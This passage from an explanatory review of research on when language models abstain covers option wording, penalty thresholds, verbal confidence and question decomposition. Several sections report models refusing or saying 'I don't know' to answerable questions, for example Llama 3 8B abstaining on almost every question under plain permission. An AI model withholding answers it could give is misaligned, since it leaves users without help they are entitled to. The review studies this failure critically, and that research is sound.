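In a second test, the researchers examined the layers of Olmo-3-7B, an open model with public versions from different stages of training. A model normally turns its internal state into scores for possible next words only after the last layer. The researchers did this after every layer, a method known as a logit lens, and tracked the score of "UNKNOWN" relative to the other two answers. Adding the option raised this score mainly in the last eight of 33 layers. In those eight layers, the average rise on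 a logarithmic scale was 13.9 for the version trained on example answers, 4.7 for the version with only pretraining and 0.6 for one trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers) without such examples.

Some rise was inevitable because the prompt without the option never mentioned the word "UNKNOWN". The differences between versions are more informative. They suggest that training on example answers makes a model more likely to use such an option, which fits the finding of Kirichenko and colleagues that abstention improved at that stage of Tülu 3's training. However, the researchers didn't check whether the earlier layers contained the correct "true" or "false", so the claim that later layers override a right answer is an inference, as they acknowledge in the paper's appendix.

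### When the right answer is missing

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, found nearly the opposite problem. They tested 17 models on medical multiple-choice questions, replacing the right answer with an abstention option. The questions came from Indian medical entrance exams (MedMCQA), the US licensing exam (MedQA) and a collection of difficult real cases that ask what the doctor should do next.

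On the real cases, GPT-5.2 chose the right answer 78.5% of the time when it was listed with three wrong ones. When "None of the Above" replaced the right answer, the model chose it 50.7% of the time and a wrong option the rest of the time. It chose "I don't know" about 25% of the time when that was the replacement, and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. Averaged over all the models, the rate for "None of the Above" was 26%, about the same as choosing at random among four options.

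The number of wrong options mattered too. With only one on the list, GPT-5.2 rejected it 83.8% of the time. Each extra option is another chance for something to look plausible. (The paper's discussion section describes GPT-5.2 as the model that abstained least, but its tables show that no other model chose "None of the Above" as often on the real cases.)

Newer models behave similarly. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two sets of medical exam questions. The prompt allowed the models to abstain, and half of the questions had no right option. The models still picked a wrong option on about 70% of those. A prompt that encouraged abstention lowered this to 48%. With that prompt, four of the models lost only about one point of accuracy on the questions that did have a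 right option. The fifth, Grok 3, improved most but also lost more right answers.

Removing the official answer sometimes leaves another correct one. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, checked 1,237 mathematics questions before using them in a similar test. They excluded 72 because another option could be right, and 47 because of errors in the answer key. One question asked for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots, and "15:60" was still an option after they removed the official answer. In medicine, the second-best next step may be reasonable, so some of the choices that CLEAR counts as wrong could be defensible. That makes the overall error rates uncertain, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 did so much worse with "I don't know" than with "None of the Above".

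### Why the wording matters

Guo and colleagues suggest that the less authority an option implies, the less likely models are to choose it. For example, "None of the Above" is a firm verdict, while "I need assistance" leaves the decision to someone else. A simpler possible explanation is that the options mean different things.

Suppose a question asks for the birthplace of the Sydney Opera House's architect and offers "Sydney", "Aalborg" and "London". A model that knows the answer is Copenhagen should choose "None of the above", because "I don't know" would be untrue. If the question were about the architect of a village library in Jutland, and the model had never learned the architect's name, "I don't know" would be the honest answer, because the model would have no grounds for rejecting every option. CLEAR counts "None of the above" and "I don't know" as the same correct action.

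Kim and Jung's experiment supports this explanation. For each of six models, they selected mathematics questions that it had solved in three separate runs, then removed the right answer from the choices. One prompt included the instruction "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN", and another included "If none of the given choices is correct, answer ABSTAIN". The table shows how often four of the models chose a wrong option anyway.

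| Model | "If you are unsure" | "If none of the given choices is correct" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 65.0% | 45.5% |

The other two models also did better with the second prompt. The first prompt is a poor description of what happens when a model works out an answer that isn't on the list, because there is no particular reason for uncertainty in that case.

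This also helps explain why "Cerulean" worked nearly as well as "Unknown". Ling and colleagues replaced the label but kept the instruction that defined it. Changing the condition for using the same label, as Kim and Jung did, had a much larger effect. In CLEAR, the wording of the option itself suggests when to use it.

*SATA-BENCH* (2025) reports a similar but smaller effect. In this test, models pick every correct option from a list, one at a time, until they choose an option that means "stop". When that option was "I don't know" instead of "None of the above", three small models tended to pick too many answers. For Llama 3 8B, the share of its picks that were correct fell from 78.7% to 75.5%. Here too, "I don't know" is an odd way to say that no correct options remain.

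### How an unused option can change the answer

Guo and colleagues also offered "None of the Above" and "I don't know" together. They told the models to choose "None of the Above" if they could confidently rule out every answer, and "I don't know" if they weren't certain enough. On average, the models chose "I don't know" on only 5% to 9% of questions, depending on the set, and a wrong answer on 52% to 71%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time.

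On the real cases, only four of the 17 models showed the expected effect of an "I don't know" option, which is to replace some of their guesses. Several others, including GPT-5.2, chose wrong answers more often when they had the option. GPT-5.2's increase was 3 points on 400 questions, which could be chance, and its wrong answers fell by 2 points on MedQA. With step-by-step prompts, four small models chose wrong answers 10 to 30 points more often on the exam questions, which is harder to dismiss as chance.

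The instructions may be partly responsible, because a model needs more confidence to choose "None of the Above" once "I don't know" is available for doubtful cases. A model that would have chosen "None of the Above" on a hunch may no longer do so, and if it also avoids "I don't know", only the wrong answers are left.

Unsure models may also change their answers whenever the list of options changes. In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) asked four small models 400 multiple-choice questions each, with and without "I don't know" as a fifth option. The totals for the 1,600 pairs of answers are as follows.

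| What happened when "I don't know" appeared | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| The model kept its answer | 1,129 |
| It chose "I don't know" | 32 |
| It switched from a right answer to a wrong one | 138 |
| It switched from a wrong answer to the right one | 153 |
| It switched from one wrong answer to another | 148 |

The models were almost 14 times as likely to switch to another ordinary answer as to choose "I don't know". Switches from right to wrong nearly balanced those from wrong to right here, but they might not with other models or question sets. Adding the option also changed the letters of some other answers, and the researchers didn't test an irrelevant fifth option for comparison. Some of the switching may therefore be unrelated to the words "I don't know".

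The switches are still a useful warning. If a program withholds every answer that changes, wrong answers fall from 40% to 20% of all questions, but the program also withholds right answers to 9% of them. This takes two queries per question, and it works even though the models almost never answer "I don't know".

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, measured the models' uncertainty more directly. They used the probability a model gave each option to calculate how many options they would need to keep to include the right one 90% of the time. Adding an abstention option to medical questions usually increased that number, and by more than deleting key details from the question did. Part of the increase may come just from having a longer list of options.

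### Do written steps help?

In CLEAR, step-by-step prompts increased abstention more than accuracy. With three wrong options, they raised the average rate of choosing "None of the Above" by 8.5 points on MedMCQA, 4.0 on MedQA and 2.4 on the real cases. When the right answer was present, average accuracy changed by +0.6, +0.7 and −2.0 points. Despite these small average changes, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 10 to 13 points on all three sets.

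Step-by-step prompting may help a model reject every option in a list by making it consider each one in turn. It raised abstention under all three wordings, but abstention rates still differed between wordings. Machcha and colleagues, however, found that it had little effect on accuracy or abstention.

On AbstentionBench, by contrast, reasoning models abstained less, but many of its questions left out information that a model could invent. CLEAR's questions were complete, and the models only had to compare the listed answers with what they knew. Asking for step-by-step reasoning doesn't prevent needless abstention either, since Ling and colleagues did so in all their main prompts.

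### Why one study finds too much abstention and the other too little

The simplest reason is that the experiments were designed differently. Ling and colleagues' main test always included the right answer among the options, so every "Unknown" was a mistake, whereas CLEAR's abstention tests never included it, so abstaining was the only correct response. A model that abstained on half of all questions regardless of content would look too cautious in the first study and too bold in the second.

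But the task matters too. In Ling and colleagues' own four-option tests, the models also abstained too little. Without the "Unknown" option, GPT-5.4-nano got nearly half of the questions wrong in LogiQA, a set of logic problems from Chinese civil-service exams. With the option, it chose "Unknown" for only 5.6% of them. On MedQA, one of the sets used in CLEAR, the three models chose it for at most 2.5% of questions, although the same models abstained on a third of the true-or-false questions.

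In formal logic, "unknown" is the correct answer when the facts neither prove nor refute the claim. A model that fails to find a proof can easily answer "unknown" even though a proof exists. Exam questions nearly always have a right option, so picking the most plausible one is usually a good strategy, and models have probably seen many examples of it in training.

The best wording therefore depends on what could be missing. An "Unknown" option is needed when a text may not settle whether a claim is true, because without it the model has to give a wrong answer whenever the claim is open. If the text is certain to settle the claim, the option mostly leads the model to stop early. For a list that may lack the right answer, "If none of these is correct, say so" is better than "If you are unsure, say so". Open-ended factual questions have no list to reject, so the prompt has to rely on the model's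 estimate of whether it knows the answer, which led Llama 3 8B to abstain on almost every question.

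## Does stating the cost of a wrong answer work better than plain permission?

An instruction such as "If you are unsure, say 'I don't know'" doesn't define "unsure". A prompt can define it by stating how many points a wrong answer loses. In most experiments, however, the size of the penalty has had little effect. Offering the option to abstain changes models' behavior much more, and a cut-off applied outside the model has often worked better than one stated in the prompt.

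### The correctness threshold

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)L points on average. That is more than zero, the score for abstaining, only if

p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the correctness threshold, which is 0.5 when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, 0.75 when it is 3 and 0.9 when it is 9. A model that assigns 80% probability to Utzon having been born in Copenhagen should therefore answer if the penalty is 1 or 3 points and abstain if it is 9.

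The prompt can instead offer a reward for abstaining. If a right answer earns R points, a wrong one loses L and abstaining earns g, answering is better when the probability p of being right satisfies p > (L + g)/(R + L). For example, Kalai and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, which makes the threshold t.

C. K. Chow published a rule of this kind in 1970 for recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits Chow's paper with showing that such a rule is optimal. But a model can follow the rule only if it has a usable estimate of p and compares it with the threshold. A model that simply abstains more often when a prompt mentions penalties is doing neither.

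### Stating the rule on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues tested four models on the full SimpleQA set, with and without the scoring rule in the prompt. When the penalty for a wrong answer was equivalent to 3 points, they began the added text with "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and explained that abstaining would count as 75% correct, so the models didn't have to work out the threshold.

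The researchers also tested a consistency check, in which the model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether its answers agree. The user gets the first answer if they agree and "I don't know" otherwise. The check uses the same idea as self-consistency and has the same weakness, since it misses a mistake that the model makes both times. It needs three calls to the model instead of one.

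The table shows average scores per question when a wrong answer costs one point.

| Model | Plain question | Rule stated | Consistency check | Rule and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped every model, and it helped GPT-5 and Grok 4 the most. Without it, GPT-5 got 49% of the questions right and 44% wrong, so it scored barely higher than a model that always abstains. But the consistency check alone, without telling the models the penalty for a wrong answer, did at least as well as the rule for three of the models and almost as well for Grok 4.

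With higher penalties, the models abstained more in all cases but one, though not nearly enough. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right with the 3-point penalty, and fewer than 90% with the 9-point penalty.

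The experiment doesn't show that stating the penalty for a wrong answer works better than plain permission, because it had no plain-permission condition. Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the rule would give developers a reason to adopt methods like the consistency check, and it did. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the check lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42 because it withheld some right answers. Once the prompt stated the rule, the check improved the score at every penalty, including zero, where the model used it to choose the better of its two answers.

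### Plain permission against a stated rule

Moon compared the two kinds of instruction directly, using 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered 500 questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA. All the rules in this table set the threshold at 0.75.

| Added to the question | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% |
| The rule, in the wording of Kalai and colleagues | 20% |
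| The rule, stated as a 3-point penalty | 24% |
| "If you do not know the answer, say 'I don't know'" | 55% |
| "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 54% |
| The rule and the "I abstain" line | 91% |

Plain permission had more than twice the effect of the stated rule. The rule's exact wording also mattered. Two paraphrases that set the same threshold produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%.

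The threshold made almost no difference. With the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 points. Abstention was already at 93%, so it had little room to rise. Without that line it had plenty of room, but it fell by 5.5 points. On average, the models also treated 13.5% of the questions inconsistently, for example by declining at a low threshold and then answering at a higher one. No threshold rule can produce that pattern if a model's estimate of p stays the same.

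The models might have ignored the threshold because they had no usable estimate of the probability that their answers were correct. Moon tested this by showing the model its own earlier answer, stating the probability that it was correct, and asking whether to give it or abstain. At a stated probability of 70%, the model should answer when the threshold is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the average score was 0.04. It rose to 0.18 when the prompt contained no actual question or answer.

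Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on the version with real questions. But raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention on ordinary questions by only about 3 points, so their ability to apply a threshold to a given number didn't carry over to their own answers.

Even training on thresholds gave fragile results. Moon trained OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, although it should have answered more at the lower threshold. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but adding the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that to over 90%.

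### Larger models and larger penalties

Moon's models were small, but several studies have found much the same in bigger ones. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The questions came from GSM8K, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions). The abstention rate barely changed as the penalty grew. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, yet the models still answered nearly every question, including on the expert exam, where they were mostly wrong. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made a negligible difference.

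These results look worse than those of Kalai and colleagues, whose models abstained more as the threshold rose. One reason may be that Wang and colleagues stated only the points, so the models had to calculate the threshold. Their prompt also told the model to "provide your best answer", which could have made it abstain less. But having to calculate the threshold can't be the whole explanation, since Moon's models ignored a threshold that the prompt stated explicitly.

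Models also abstain when they shouldn't. According to Moon, an earlier study found that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the instructed threshold was only 10%.

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, found that the same models answered too often under some scoring rules and refused too often under others. They gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four-option multiple-choice questions and varied the points for right and wrong answers. In the most extreme case, a right answer scored nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never help. On the main GPQA set, the models still refused only 6% to 42% of the questions, depending on the model. When a right answer scored 8 points and a wrong one lost 1, even a random guess would gain points on average, but the models still refused some questions.

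The same models could handle the odds when they had no question to answer. In a pure gambling version, where they chose among boxes, they refused 93% to 99% of the time in that extreme case. Wu and colleagues conclude that models can answer, estimate confidence and weigh payoffs separately, but struggle to combine these skills.

They therefore split the work into three calls, in which the model answered the question, estimated the probability that its answer was right, and then used the stated points to decide whether to give it. The table shows average scores when a wrong answer lost 8 points and a right one earned 1, so the threshold was 0.89. Always refusing would score zero.

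| Prompt | MedQA | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of points | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 |
| Points stated | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 |
| All three steps in one prompt | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 |
| Three separate calls | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 |

Stating the points helped only slightly. Separate calls helped much more, apparently because the models then calculated the expected score explicitly, which they seldom did in a single prompt. Two early reasoning models also benefited. DeepSeek-R1's score on GPQA rose from −1.41 with the points stated to −0.23 with separate calls. But always refusing would still have beaten the separate calls on two of the three tests. When the penalty for a wrong answer was small, separate calls lowered the average score, because the models kept refusing questions that were worth a guess. The researchers advise leaving out the option to refuse in such cases.

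### I-CALM: payoffs, confidence and principles

Zong and colleagues combined stated payoffs with two other additions to the prompt. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4, which sets the threshold for answering at (1 + 0.4)/(1 + 1) = 0.7. The model must also report its verbal confidence as a number between 0 and 1. A system prompt lists five principles, or norms, about truthfulness, humility, evidence, responsibility and clarity, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." As in their test of plain permission, a model that says "I don't know" must then give its best guess.

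The researchers tested GPT-5-mini on PopQA with each part of the method removed in turn. They also compared the full method with a simple confidence cut-off, set to keep the same number of answers. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows how many points each version earns per 1,000 questions under the announced payoffs.

| Version | Coverage | False-answer rate | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
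| Full I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 338 |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% | about 200 |
| Without confidence | 25% | 26% | about 420 |
| Without principles | 69% | 42% | 237 |
| Confidence cut-off | 56% | 32% | 374 |
| Plain permission | 29% | 22% | 446 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0% | – | 400 |

The full method scored worse than a model that never answers, under the method's own stated payoffs. Of the answers it gave, 64% were right, and it needed more than 70% to score better than never answering. Plain permission to say "I don't know" scored best, although that prompt didn't mention points.

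The announced payoffs may not match what a user wants. If abstaining scores zero, the full method and plain permission score almost the same, 164 and 162 points. The full method gives 138 more right answers per 1,000 questions, but also 136 more wrong ones. The full method would suit someone who wants more answers and can check them.

Zong and colleagues judge the method mainly by its selectivity, which is the share of would-be wrong answers that the model withholds minus the share of would-be right ones. With the full method, GPT-5-mini withheld 64% of the wrong answers and 19% of the right ones, a difference of 44 points after rounding. Plain permission scored 35, and each of the three versions with a part removed also scored below 44. The confidence cut-off, a much simpler method, was slightly more selective for this model, with a score of 48.

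The paper reports an average improvement of 28.7% over the cut-off across three models, but most of that comes from Llama 3 8B, which improved by 78%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved by 16%, and GPT-5-mini got 8% worse. Llama also gained the most in coverage. It had almost stopped answering when given plain permission, but with the full method it answered 45% of the questions, though about half of those answers were wrong. A Gemini user would hardly notice the difference from plain permission, with coverage at 71% instead of 70% and the false-answer rate at 32.2% instead of 32.5%.

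On the harder SimpleQA Verified, the full method didn't make GPT-5-mini's answers any more reliable. The model withheld 26% of them, but 87.1% of the rest were wrong, compared with 87.3% when it answered everything. The cut-off lowered the error rate only to 84.6%.

In the ablations, asking for a confidence score made GPT-5-mini much more willing to answer, perhaps because it could express doubt through a low score instead of abstaining. The principles made it more cautious. Any one of them alone reduced the false-answer rate from 41.8% to between 36.5% and 39.5%, even "Honor reason, clarity, and understanding", which offers little guidance on when to abstain. Zong and colleagues argue that different principles have different effects. But they didn't test an irrelevant system prompt of similar length, so part of the effect may come from the principles' solemn tone rather than their content.

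### How GPT-5-mini reacted to the numbers

Zong and colleagues also varied the payoffs, which allows a direct comparison with the correctness threshold. The figures below are for GPT-5-mini on PopQA, with confidence scores but without the principles. The coverage figures marked "about" are calculated from other published results.

| Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Threshold | Coverage | False-answer rate |
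|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | No reward stated | 0.5 | 84.8% | 48.6% |
| +1 | −1 | +0.2 | 0.6 | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.7 | 68.9% | 41.8% |
| +1 | −1 | +0.8 | 0.9 | 64.8% | 40.0% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 0.994 | 69.4% | 42.5% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.014 | about 75% | 44.5% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | about 43% | 28.5% |

Offering any reward for abstaining lowered coverage by 16 points. After that, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 lowered it by only 4 more. Increasing the penalty from 1 point to 100 should have stopped the model from answering unless it was almost certain, but coverage rose very slightly, and more than 40% of the answers were still wrong. (The paper's own comparison lists 56.4% as the coverage with a 1-point penalty, but the rest of that row matches the version with 68.9%.)

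The model's behavior changed most with the 40-point reward for abstaining. It still answered about 43% of the questions, although "I don't know" would always have earned 40 times as much as a right answer. Multiplying all the point values by 10, 100 or 1,000 changed little. That is correct, because the threshold for answering stays the same, but a model whose answers didn't depend on the point values would produce the same result.

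### How reliable is verbal confidence?

If models don't apply a threshold themselves, someone else can apply it to the confidence they report. This works only if their reported confidence is close to their real probability of being right, and often it isn't. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini's confidence on Humanity's Last Exam averaged 91% and differed from its accuracy by an average of 84 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash had a gap of 50 points on that exam but only 6 on GPQA Diamond, where it answered far more questions correctly. Stated confidence is therefore least reliable on hard questions, where users especially need a warning.

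The wording of the request explains little of the problem. Zong and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for its confidence using four phrasings and several scales, such as 0 to 1 and 0 to 20. The results barely changed, and the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy stayed at about 40 points. The stated confidence did contain some information, since it correlated at about 0.54 with the probability the model gave to the words of its answer.

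Confidence scores may also measure something other than the chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence. Later, each model was given its own answer and had to either show it to a user or say "I don't know". The models had not been told about this step when they gave their ratings.

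Kumaran measured how well confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, using AUROC, where 50% is no better than chance. Verbal confidence scored between 51% and 68%, while the probability the model assigned to its chosen option scored between 62% and 80%. But verbal confidence was better than that probability at predicting whether the model would later keep its answer, typically by 13 points for ratings in words and 20 for numbers. After Kumaran statistically removed what the two measures had in common, what remained of verbal confidence still predicted whether the model would keep its answer but barely predicted whether the answer was correct. This gap between predicting the model's later decision and predicting correctness also appeared in four reasoning models.

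This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that models' decisions don't follow their stated confidence, though the two seem to conflict. Within one setting, a model is more likely to withhold the answers it rates lowest, but it doesn't move the cut-off when the penalty changes.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

Wang and colleagues applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence after it had answered. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 points or more, this improved the scores of all ten models, often by a lot. They adjusted the scores for the size of the penalty, so that abstaining on everything gives 0 and getting everything wrong gives nearly −1. GPT-5-mini rose from −0.54 to −0.09, and GPT-5-nano from −0.69 to −0.004. No model scored above zero, so on this exam the threshold helped mostly by making the models abstain. On GPQA Diamond, where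 the models knew more, nine of the ten finished above zero when averaged over all penalties, and the threshold improved every score.

Correcting the model's confidence first should help, and Moon tested a way to do it. In a new conversation, the model judged whether its earlier answer was true, and Moon read the probability it gave to "True" instead of asking for a number. Moon used questions with known answers to measure how often the model was right at each level, and could then convert the raw probability into a realistic one.

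| Threshold | Coverage with outside threshold | Right answers among those given | Coverage with rule and "I abstain" line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 71% | 7% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 82% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 89% | 8% |

Coverage now falls as the penalty for mistakes rises, as it should. The outside threshold clearly beat the prompt at 0.5, where the prompt made the models withhold far too many answers. At 0.75 the two scored about the same, and at 0.9 neither did much better or worse than never answering.

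These results depend on having enough suitable questions for the correction. When Moon used TriviaQA to correct the probabilities and then applied them to PopQA's more obscure questions, the outside threshold let through too many wrong answers at 0.75, and the score fell below that of always abstaining. In a separate test with OLMo 3 at the same threshold, a correction based on 100 questions with known answers did slightly worse than always abstaining, while one based on 200 did slightly better. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which some providers don't offer.

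## How does splitting a question into parts help a model answer it?

Question decomposition helps most when a model has learned every fact it needs but fails to combine them in a single step. Unlike permission instructions and stated penalties, it doesn't ask the model to withhold anything. It can also make answers worse, because a mistake in one part usually makes the whole answer wrong.

### Four ways to split a question

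In 2022 and 2023, researchers published four widely cited procedures for splitting questions. In each, people write a few examples of split questions for the prompt, and the model then writes the sub-questions for a new question. The example question is again "Which city is the birthplace of the architect of the Sydney Opera House?"

In least-to-most prompting, the model lists all the sub-questions before answering any of them (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022, *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*). If the question is where the designer of the Sydney Opera House was born, the first call might return only one sub-question, "Who designed the Sydney Opera House?" The next call gives the model some solved examples and this sub-question, and the model answers "Jørn Utzon". The last call adds that answer to the prompt and ends with the original question,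 so the model only has to supply Utzon's birthplace.

In self-ask, which Press, Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2022, the model writes a follow-up question, answers it, and then writes the next one, all in one continuous text that ends with "So the final answer is: Copenhagen". *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) explains that a search engine can answer the follow-up questions instead. The method is then no longer closed-book.

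*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) uses separate prompts for splitting a question and for answering its parts. A "decomposer" prompt has the model write the next sub-question and name a handler for it, usually another prompt with examples of that one kind of question. An ordinary program passes the sub-question to the handler and the answer back to the decomposer. When the decomposer signals that there are no more sub-questions, the program returns the last answer. A handler can also be a calculator or a search engine, or it can split its sub-question further.

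*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduces factored decomposition. The model drafts a list of sub-questions, in which one may refer to the answer to another, such as "Which city was the person in answer 1 born in?" It answers each sub-question in a fresh conversation that contains nothing else about the task, and updates the list as answers come in. In a final call, the model receives the original question with all the sub-questions and answers.

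| Procedure | When the model writes the sub-questions | What it sees when it looks up the birthplace, apart from examples |
|---|---|---|
| Least-to-most | All at the start | The first sub-question and answer, then the original question |
| Self-ask | One at a time | The original question and everything written since |
| Decomposed prompting | One at a time, from a separate prompt | Usually only "Which city was Jørn Utzon born in?" |
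| Factored decomposition | A list at the start, which it revises | Only "Which city was Jørn Utzon born in?" |

A user who tells a chatbot to split a question and answer the parts in one reply gets something close to self-ask. To keep the contexts separate, the user would have to start a new conversation for each part or write a short program.

### Knowing both facts and still failing

Press and colleagues also named the problem that splitting should solve, the compositionality gap. To measure it, researchers ask a model every sub-question separately and keep the multi-hop questions for which it gets all the parts right. The gap is the share of these that it still gets wrong when asked the whole question:

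gap = (all parts right, whole wrong) ÷ (all parts right)

Press and colleagues measured the gap between accuracy on single-fact questions and accuracy on questions that combine facts, using GPT-3 models of different sizes. *LLM Guided Inductive Inference for Solving Compositional Problems* (2023) reports that one of their datasets, Compositional Celebrities, has about 8,600 questions that each require two facts. Larger models answered more single-fact questions correctly, but their accuracy on combined questions rose more slowly, so the gap didn't shrink.

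Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap again on newer models. They used 100 examples from each of four tasks, such as finding the birth year of a book's author, or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result.

| Models compared | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% → 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% → 49% |
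| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% → 18% |

Here the gap did shrink as the models got larger, but by less each time, and it didn't shrink at all between the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the largest one. The tasks and prompt format both differed from those of Press and colleagues, so it isn't clear whether newer models behave differently or the earlier result depended on the test.

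The gap persists in much more recent models when they can't write out intermediate steps. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with reasoning switched off. They correctly answered only 37% to 64% of two-hop questions from memory, and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops, although they had memorized every fact involved. When the prompt supplied the facts, under invented names and mixed with decoys, the same models got at least 94% right for up to three hops. Their difficulty is therefore in linking facts they have to recall.

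Smaller networks trained from scratch are slow to learn to combine facts. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), every model correctly answered at least 99% of simple questions about a person's year of birth, but most did little better than guessing on a version that also required a fact about a second person. Only the largest, with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50%. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) used questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?" For a held-out group of people, a model could name the friend and give the friend's birthday, but almost always failed the combined question.

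Splitting a question may help because a transformer has a limited number of layers. To answer the whole question at once, the model has to find Utzon's name in its earlier layers and use it to look up a city in the later ones. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier research found that the linking name often appears inside the model, but the later layers don't use it. Writing "Jørn Utzon" as the answer to a sub-question puts the name in the text the model reads before the next step, just as writing "84" did with the number in the baker's problem.

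Models don't always need the middle step. When Khandelwal and Pavlick examined a small Llama model with a logit lens, they saw the English antonym of a word appear before the antonym's Spanish translation. But when the model correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director's name. Perhaps it had learned a direct association between the film and the year. Splitting a question that a model answers this way doesn't help, and may make the answer worse if the model can't name the director.

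### The early gains

Least-to-most prompting became known for its result on SCAN, a test in which a model translates artificial commands into actions. For example, "look thrice after jump" means one jump followed by three looks. In the hardest version, the test commands need longer action sequences than any in the training data. The table compares least-to-most prompting with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on the same GPT-3 variant.

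| Test | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer sequences | 16.2% | 99.7% |
| Joining the last letters of 12 words | 31.8% | 74.0% |
| DROP, number questions about football reports | 59.6% | 73.4% |
| DROP, other number questions | 74.8% | 82.5% |
| GSM8K, all problems | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| GSM8K, problems with five or more steps | 39.1% | 45.2% |

Specialised systems had needed more than 15,000 training examples to solve SCAN, whereas this prompt used 14 examples of translated commands and 8 of split commands. But SCAN commands are unusually easy to split, because words such as "and" and "after" mark the boundaries between parts. The benefit on GSM8K was small, and on two-step problems accuracy fell from 76.7% to 74.5%. All of these tests put the necessary information in the prompt, so they provide little evidence about whether splitting a question helps a model recall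 facts.

Results for the other procedures were positive but harder to interpret. In the survey, self-ask scored a few points higher than chain-of-thought prompting on three multi-hop tests. Khot and colleagues connected their multi-hop prompts to a search engine, so their gains there don't show the effect of splitting alone. On two sets of arithmetic problems, they used a second call only to read the final answer out of a chain of thought, which raised accuracy from 78% to 95% on MultiArith and from 36% to 51% on GSM8K. These gains came from better marking, not better reasoning, because the usual method looked for a number after the words "answer is" and missed correct answers phrased differently.

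### Do the written steps determine the answer?

A reader can check an answer by its reasoning only if the model used that reasoning. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful when it reflects how the model reached its answer. Since nobody can observe this directly, Radhakrishnan and colleagues changed parts of the reasoning or the question and looked at how the answer changed. They used a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3 and 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets.

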